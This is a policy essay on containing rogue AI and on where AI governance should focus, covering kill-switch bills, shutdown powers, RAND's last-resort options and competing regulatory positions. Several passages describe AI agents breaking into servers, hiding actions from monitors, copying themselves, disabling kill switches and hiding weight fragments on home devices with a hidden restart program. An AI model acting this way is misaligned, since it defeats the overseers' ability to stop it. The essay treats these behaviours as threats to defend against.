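Most national powers have a similar mismatch. In the United States, the president can close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. No court has settled whether that covers the internet, or whether an AI system with no country behind it could count as a threat of war. British ministers can have the telecoms regulator suspend a network provider to protect public safety or national security. Australia's powers go further, because the government can have its signals intelligence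 agency intervene in a company's systems if the company cannot or will not deal with a serious cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which includes some data centres.

A government can disconnect most of a country from the internet when a few companies provide its access. Egypt did this in January 2011, cutting off nearly all traffic in one night and keeping it off for five days. The OECD estimated the direct cost at around $90 million. A country that does more of its banking and medicine online would lose far more. In October 2025, an accidental fault at a group of Amazon Web Services data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, airlines and messaging services for much of a day.

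No international body can order a shutdown, so each government would have to act in its own territory. The agent could keep running wherever a government refused.

### The kill-switch bills

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the US government a clearer power over individual companies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In August, Lieu was still urging Congress to act (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026, from Lieu's office). Like the chip bills, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 2027.

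The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that buys 40 million H100-hours, or

$$(4 \times 10^{7}) \times 3{,}600 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \approx 5.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which lies between the EU threshold and the American state ones. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

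Such companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, suspend particular users and shut the model down completely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and records, tell users and confirm that it had complied, and officials would check. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours or go to court, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

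The definition of an incident is broad enough to include a model hiding an action from a monitor, even if nobody is harmed. But it excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". That exclusion might have applied to the Hugging Face breach, although lawyers could argue that breaking into another company's servers goes beyond a test. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, which may explain why the definition doesn't clearly cover such a case.

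Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the main objection, that a model might copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch. A company's switch also cannot stop someone from running stolen weights or a downloaded open-weight model. Lieu replies that advanced closed models are already hacking other companies. This is a good reply for now, because the agents in the 2026 incidents depended on machines their developers controlled. It will weaken if agents learn to pay for their own computing, or if open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

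For now, getting companies to use the switch is a bigger problem than making sure they have one. OpenAI could have stopped its test on 27 June and decided not to. An emergency order would have helped only if officials had known about the alert, and with a 15-day reporting deadline they would probably have found out too late. The better argument for the bill is that it would make companies prove their switches work. In Computer Weekly, TJ Marlin, whose company sells AI security software, argues that the public shouldn't have to take a company's word for this. He also prefers to ask whether anyone can stop the harm, with the system on or off.

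Shutting down a widely used model would also hurt its customers, a concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). Under the bill, officials would first consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. A hospital, for example, could switch to an earlier version only if someone had kept it ready and tested the hospital's software with it.

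The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 3 September by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would direct NIST to publish standards and best practices for organisations that use AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Common Dreams reports that the guidelines would be voluntary. The bill would not create an off switch. The practices that NIST and two other agencies published in October already cover some of the same material.

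### Three last resorts

If copies of a rogue AI had spread around the world, a government might look for something it could do alone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options. It assumes an imminent threat to human well-being and the survival of the US government, so an option can be worth considering even if it would do enormous damage.

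In a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse*, a nuclear weapon explodes above the atmosphere and induces high voltages in electronics below. A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take some 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

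$$\frac{0.1 \times 150{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 150.$$

A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse about tenfold, so the servers inside a data centre could survive an attack that disabled the power grid outside. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might answer with their own weapons. Vermeer thinks that even if the pulse worked, it could hurt people's ability to fight back more than it hurt the AI system.

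A *global internet shutdown* could target the protocols that direct traffic. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and if all the largest providers withdrew their announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these providers are outside the United States. The US government has more influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the US. If those servers were shut down, however, local copies of their records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI system could store the numerical addresses and do without names.

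Physically disconnecting the network would be harder to evade. More than 1,500 exchange points connect networks to one another, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would carry some of the remaining traffic. None of these methods would delete any copies of the AI, and responders would have to search for them without using the internet.

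The third option is *specialised defensive AI*. One type would copy itself onto the same machines as the rogue system and use up their computing power. Another would hunt the system and delete it. To win, the hunter might need as much independence as its target, so people might lose control of it too. Its advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres, while a rogue agent would have to steal computing power. Vermeer considers defensive AI the most likely of the three options to work, but it is still speculative.

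He left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so his pessimism applies to action by one country against a threat that has already spread worldwide. Even in that case, he thinks governments would have better options if they had agreed on a joint response beforehand.

### Removing the threat and restarting

Containment stops a threat from spreading but doesn't remove it. If responders reconnect a network while a copy survives, the copy may soon spread again, so Gruetzemacher makes removal a separate step before any controls are eased. After an accident, removal may only mean disabling the channel through which agents were triggering one another.

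An adversary may have prepared for a shutdown. In one example, an agent hides pieces of its weights on many home devices. It also leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the agent when reports suggest that responders are relaxing their controls.

Storing the pieces would be fairly easy. A 375-gigabyte model would fit on 375 devices at one gigabyte each, or on 3,750 with ten copies of every piece. If each device could upload 20 megabits per second, a server could collect a full set in about seven minutes. Running the model is harder. Gruetzemacher imagines it running across the home devices, but admits this would be very slow. A fast restart would therefore need a server with enough memory. Responders who cannot search every home could concentrate on the large servers and let each one back online only after checking what it runs.

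He suggests a "safe mode" for this purpose, in which data centres restart with limited functions while staff look for remaining threats. Responders could also keep some networks disconnected indefinitely or replace the equipment, but he doubts anyone would do either unless the incident had come close to an existential disaster. Hunting AI could help at this stage too, when speed matters less than during containment.

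Recovery depends on what survived the shutdown, so a company can prepare by deliberately keeping an offline copy of its essential data. In 2017, the NotPetya malware crippled the shipping company Maersk, which then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Maersk could rebuild its directory of users and machines because a power cut in Ghana happened to have taken one copy offline when the attack came.

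Countries also depend on outside help to restore power. After Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, operators restored most of the supply within a day, partly with electricity from France and Morocco. In a Class 2 shutdown, the neighbours might be without power as well. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to be more willing to order a shutdown if they know their country can get through it. Stored food, medicine and spare power equipment would therefore also make containment more credible.

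### China's emergency planning

China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI security among the risks that officials must prepare for. Later that year, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a guide to handling incidents at generative AI services, with four grades of severity. Other guidance from 2025 lists loss of human control as a risk.

Chinese reporting deadlines are much shorter than American ones. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have had four. California allows 15 days for most critical AI incidents. The Chinese rules concern harm to networks and data, so they might not cover an agent that misbehaves without damaging either.

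The government also has clearer authority to disconnect people. The Cybersecurity Law lets it temporarily limit communications in a particular region during a major security incident, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. The authorities had already cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in 2009. A government with this power could contain an AI threat quickly, but it could also use an alleged threat to justify silencing people.

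### When to involve other countries

Some proposals would define in advance when an incident becomes an international matter. In a 2024 statement from Venice, scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere called for national AI safety authorities to agree on tripwires, incident reports and contingency plans. The United States and China could use their new incident channel for such reports once they agree on which incidents to share.

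Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event if it meets at least two of four criteria: the event is serious, it is unusual, it might spread abroad, and it might lead to limits on travel or trade. An AI version could keep the first three criteria and replace the fourth with whether stopping the incident requires action in another country. The table applies this hypothetical test to three cases.

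| Case | Serious harm? | Unusual? | Could spread abroad? | Needs action abroad? | Notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes its own company's database | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hugging Face breach | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copies on rented servers in three countries | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two positive answers are a low bar, which is reasonable because a notification doesn't commit anyone to a shutdown. A request to switch off servers abroad should require stronger evidence, such as a sample of the agent's code or traffic that the other country's experts can check. To leave fewer copies of the agent out of reach, governments could also agree beforehand on who receives the request at night and how long a host has to isolate a server.

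Countries may still hesitate to report. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. If a country reports an escaped agent, its AI companies might lose foreign customers just as quickly. An agreement could reduce that fear by limiting any restrictions to the model involved and ending them once the developer has accounted for every copy.

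## Competing cases for where to concentrate effort

Emergency plans deal with threats that have already got past every other safeguard. People who want to stop threats earlier disagree about which intervention point should get most of the money, staff and political attention. Five positions have serious defenders. Their proposals overlap considerably, but each rests on a different assumption about how AI will cause harm.

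### Compute first

Sastry, Heim and colleagues conclude in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest of AI's inputs to regulate. They would apply controls only to specialised AI chips, not to ordinary computers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track high-end AI chips and stop smugglers from supplying them to terrorists and small hostile states. It compares the chips to uranium, which gave the states that secured it the means to enforce rules and negotiate treaties. Between great powers, the plan relies on deterrence. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project by hacking a training run or, at the extreme, bombing a data centre.

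The position assumes that dangerous abilities will continue to require many specialised chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the familiar ways around that requirement, such as distillation and longer reasoning after training. Monitoring how people run models doesn't fully solve the problem because, as *Beyond Training* points out, a monitor that detects dangerous work by its compute use will miss the same work once it needs less compute.

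*The LLM Mirage* (2026) attributes the focus on compute to convenience, since officials can inspect and license chips under the kind of export controls that governments already run. That may explain the policy's popularity, but it doesn't show that the policy fails. A control that officials know how to use has some value even if it gets weaker every year.

Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls will get weaker, but argue that society should use the large clusters it can govern to build defences against whatever people can later do with clusters too small to govern. On this view, compute controls mainly give defenders time, and their value depends on how defenders use it.

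The deterrence plan is also difficult because security at the leading AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists yet weak enough for rival states to look inside and interfere, as Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They also rate the risk of war under the plan as high. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing that risk by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, opening data centres to some outside scrutiny and building them far from cities.

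### Companies first

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of models. Its sample wording would cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plan to spend that much in the current one.

Their main argument is that many dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to guard a valuable training method or to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might also have one model that is a skilled agent but lacks dangerous knowledge about pathogens, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Together, the two could be much more dangerous than either alone.

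They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs are approved one at a time, since a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory.

With a spending trigger, legislators would also avoid some awkward questions that compute thresholds raise, such as whether to count the compute a developer used for a failed experiment or to generate training data. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

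The Hugging Face breach supports this position, because rules about how a company handles its experiments and alerts could have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

The position assumes that the worst dangers arise at a few big spenders. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten such companies in the United States. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. With so few companies, an attempt would also be obvious.

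Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below the trigger. They reply that the biggest developers will still pose their own risks, which society needs to understand. For other developers, they admit they have no very good answer, though they think heavy investment in protecting infrastructure would be justified.

Regulating companies also requires a regulator they don't control. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. The US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer. According to Lawfare, critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would stifle companies. A supervising agency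 and the federal courts could hear appeals against the organisation's decisions, but appeals correct rules that are too strict more readily than rules that are too weak.

### Uses and deployments first

Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, separates regulating how people use AI from regulating frontier development, though calls for AI regulation often combine the two. Governments can regulate use within their own borders, and already do. Frontier development is harder to regulate because a government cannot easily verify what developers in other countries are doing.

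Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give a different reason in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Like Anderljung and Hazell, they think harm is easier to recognise at later steps than in a request to a model. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. Email filters and browser warnings use more of the context, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

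This position assumes that an AI system does serious harm only after someone puts it to use, so that there is a use to regulate. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not working for any customer. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model may learn to deceive during training, and its users, some of whom could be its victims, would have little chance of noticing.

Rules on use can also burden far more people than rules on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A company advertising a job on social media might have needed one, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

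Narayanan and Kapoor answer the second objection well by proposing rules for tasks rather than whole industries. For example, an insurer's software for reading scanned forms doesn't need the same checks as software that rejects claims. They answer the first by arguing that organisations give a system important work only after it has behaved well in less important work. That describes how a careful company adopts a product but doesn't cover an agent that causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

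### Resilience first

Kapoor and Narayanan take the argument further in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the same institute. They object to relying on restrictions that keep powerful AI in a few hands, because one breakthrough that makes training cheap could undo all of them at once. If restrictions delay wide access by only a few months, they say, the urgent task is to prepare for when everyone has the capability.

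Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is fuzzing, in which a program feeds software large amounts of unexpected input to find flaws. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained a great deal from fuzzers, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a time teenagers could take down major websites.

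In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), a researcher at RAND, argues for resilience on the grounds of national advantage. Jackson borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Companies are now adding unpredictable agents to such systems. Jackson therefore expects frequent incidents that fall short of catastrophe, and thinks countries should compete on what they gain from AI after subtracting the damage.

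Suppose one country gains $500 billion a year from advanced AI and loses 40% of it to accidents and misuse. Another starts two years later, gains the same amount each year and loses only 10%. Their totals after *t* years, in billions of dollars, are equal when

$$300t = 450(t-2), \qquad t = 6.$$

The country that started late is ahead from the seventh year on. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a two-year lead may matter less than the ability to limit damage.

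The calculation also shows that the position assumes no single incident is bad enough to end the competition. Barnett and Scher object that some weapons, particularly biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* challenges the reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's view, arguing that gradual early effects would not imply that AI will keep resembling past technologies. Its author still thinks their policy conclusions may be right, because defenders will need powerful AI too.

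Narayanan and Kapoor reply that checks on materials and equipment can still stop someone who wants a biological weapon. They regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative and want governments to be ready to change course if the evidence changes. They also cautiously support releasing model weights openly as a way to spread defences, though they admit this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Open releases would also make it harder for governments to change course, because they could not recall the weights.

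They also admit that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the US government has a poor record of providing. This is the weakest part of their position, because recommending faster updates in a report won't speed up the hospital that takes four months to install one.

### Halting frontier training

Governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction. No defence after the fact would help, so they want governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI until researchers know how to make it safe.

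*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) focuses on training because running a frontier model takes far fewer chips than training one. Ordinary training also leaves many copies of the model on different chips, so its developer cannot prove to a rival state that it has deleted them all. A government that waits until a model is dangerous would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead.

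| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research towards superintelligence, or that undermines verification | Banned |

If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, as assumed earlier, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the ban's compute threshold. But eight are enough to run a large open-weight model, so the draft would not stop anyone from misusing models that already exist. Scher and colleagues intend to leave current AI in use because they think it is not yet dangerous enough to justify further restrictions.

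The ban on research is there because algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. The number of years until it can be trained at the 10²⁴ limit is

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}.$$

Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60, which give from about four years down to just over one. Without limits on research, the treaty might therefore need a lower threshold almost as soon as countries had ratified it.

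The case for a halt assumes both that superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic and that states can verify a halt. Scher and colleagues start from expert estimates of around a 10% chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such numbers have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. That is a fair criticism of the 10% figure, but it applies equally to any claim that the chance is negligible.

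Feasibility is a more immediate objection. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, and that the treaty would give up some of AI's benefits and could help authoritarian governments. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They reply that countries could introduce the system in stages. Barnett points to the nuclear arms treaties under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust.

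Barnett's immediate requests are much smaller than a halt. Governments would record where AI chips are, steer small customers towards renting chips instead of buying them, keep chip manufacture concentrated, and fund research on monitoring. He argues for doing this early because nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance. Someone who rejects a halt could still support most of these steps, since they would also help enforce export controls.

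### Where each link has leverage

People disagree partly because they are thinking about different threats. The table gives a rough rating of how useful each link is against four of them, once the model involved exists.

| Link | Misuse of a hosted model | Misuse of an open-weight model | Localised loss of control | Distributed loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Weak: others already own them | Weak: one server is enough | Weak: the developer already has them | Some: copies need scarce servers |
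| Data centres and cloud | Weak: they rarely see requests | Some: they can drop a renter, but not a private owner | Strong: the operator can cut power and network links | Some: each host reaches only its own machines |
| Frontier developer | Some: it can train the model to refuse | Strong before release, weak after | Strong: it has the logs and can stop the work | Some: it knows the model but cannot reach every copy |
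| Model weights | Some: secrecy keeps users on a monitored service | Strong before release, none after | Strong: guarded weights are hard to copy out | Weak: copies are already out |
| Online service | Strong: it reads requests and can ban users | None: the user doesn't need it | Weak: the agent may not use it | Some: it can cut off agents that rent their reasoning |
| Steps after the model | Varies: better for DNA orders than for hacking | Varies in the same way, but little else remains | Some: victims can detect and block a break-in | Some: patches and login checks slow the spread |

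Chip controls do badly in the table because the table starts after training. These controls and a halt on training mostly affect which models will exist in a few years and who will have them. They could prevent some future threats in all four columns but would do little about a threat this week. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rules would help most in the third column, and would help in the second only if they led a developer not to publish a dangerous model.

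### Power at the choke points

Whoever holds a choke point gains power over everyone who depends on it and can use that power for purposes unrelated to safety. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. A company that doesn't know the criteria cannot easily challenge a decision and has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who decide.

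Leicht argues that government control of frontier AI could last. Governments failed to suppress encryption software because people could copy it freely, but frontier AI depends on large, visible infrastructure. A government that controlled the chips and the best models could also use those models to watch for anyone building their own.

Concentration also has technical drawbacks. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit all the products built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that only researchers at the few companies developing these models would have the access needed to study them properly.

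Defenders of strong controls acknowledge the problem, and Sastry and colleagues warn about it. In their comparison of four possible futures, Barnett and Scher rate their preferred halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for locking in a bad regime. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course carries more authoritarian risk than their treaty would. They may be right, but a worldwide system for tracking chips and questioning researchers would be useful to a government that wanted to silence people.

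However, a handful of companies already hold the choke points, so leaving them alone would not spread out the power. It therefore matters who can check whoever holds them. Leicht would protect whistleblowers, give outside evaluators a formal role, and keep civilian agencies involved so that AI oversight does not disappear into classified work. He also wants Congress to legislate soon, because laws written during a crisis tend to give more power to the executive. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

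### Choosing measures without settling the dispute

In August 2026, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, looked for measures that would make sense whichever side turned out to be right. They were responding to the AI employees' letter on pacing, and were not sure that slowing AI research would do more good than harm. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, require each measure to meet five criteria:

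1. It targets only development work that could cause serious, irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes a serious risk.
4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulatory body that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

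One of their measures is to ask companies to publish more about how far they have automated their own research, how they manage the risks and what drives AI progress in general. This easily meets the second and fifth criteria, because it doesn't restrict any product or need a regulator. It is also cheap, and the information would be useful even if automation stalled. It fits the first criterion less well because general AI progress includes a lot of harmless work, though publishing facts about that work doesn't stop anyone from doing it.

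The fourth criterion is the hardest for a voluntary measure to meet. A cautious company that publishes its methods may help a rival that publishes nothing. Fist and colleagues reply that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the technical information already. They would also let companies withhold the newest breakthroughs.

Another proposed measure is for Congress to make some transparency compulsory. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. Developers would have to explain publicly how they decide to use a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from that use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Compulsory transparency does better on the fourth criterion, at least among American companies, because careless developers would have the same duties as careful ones. It costs more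 than voluntary disclosure, but incident reports would be useful even if AI never automated research, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

The bill is harder to judge on the fifth criterion. A duty to report gives the government much less power than a licence would, because it does not by itself let an official block a model. But the reports on internal use would be confidential, so outsiders might never find out if the Commerce Department ignored a warning in one of them.
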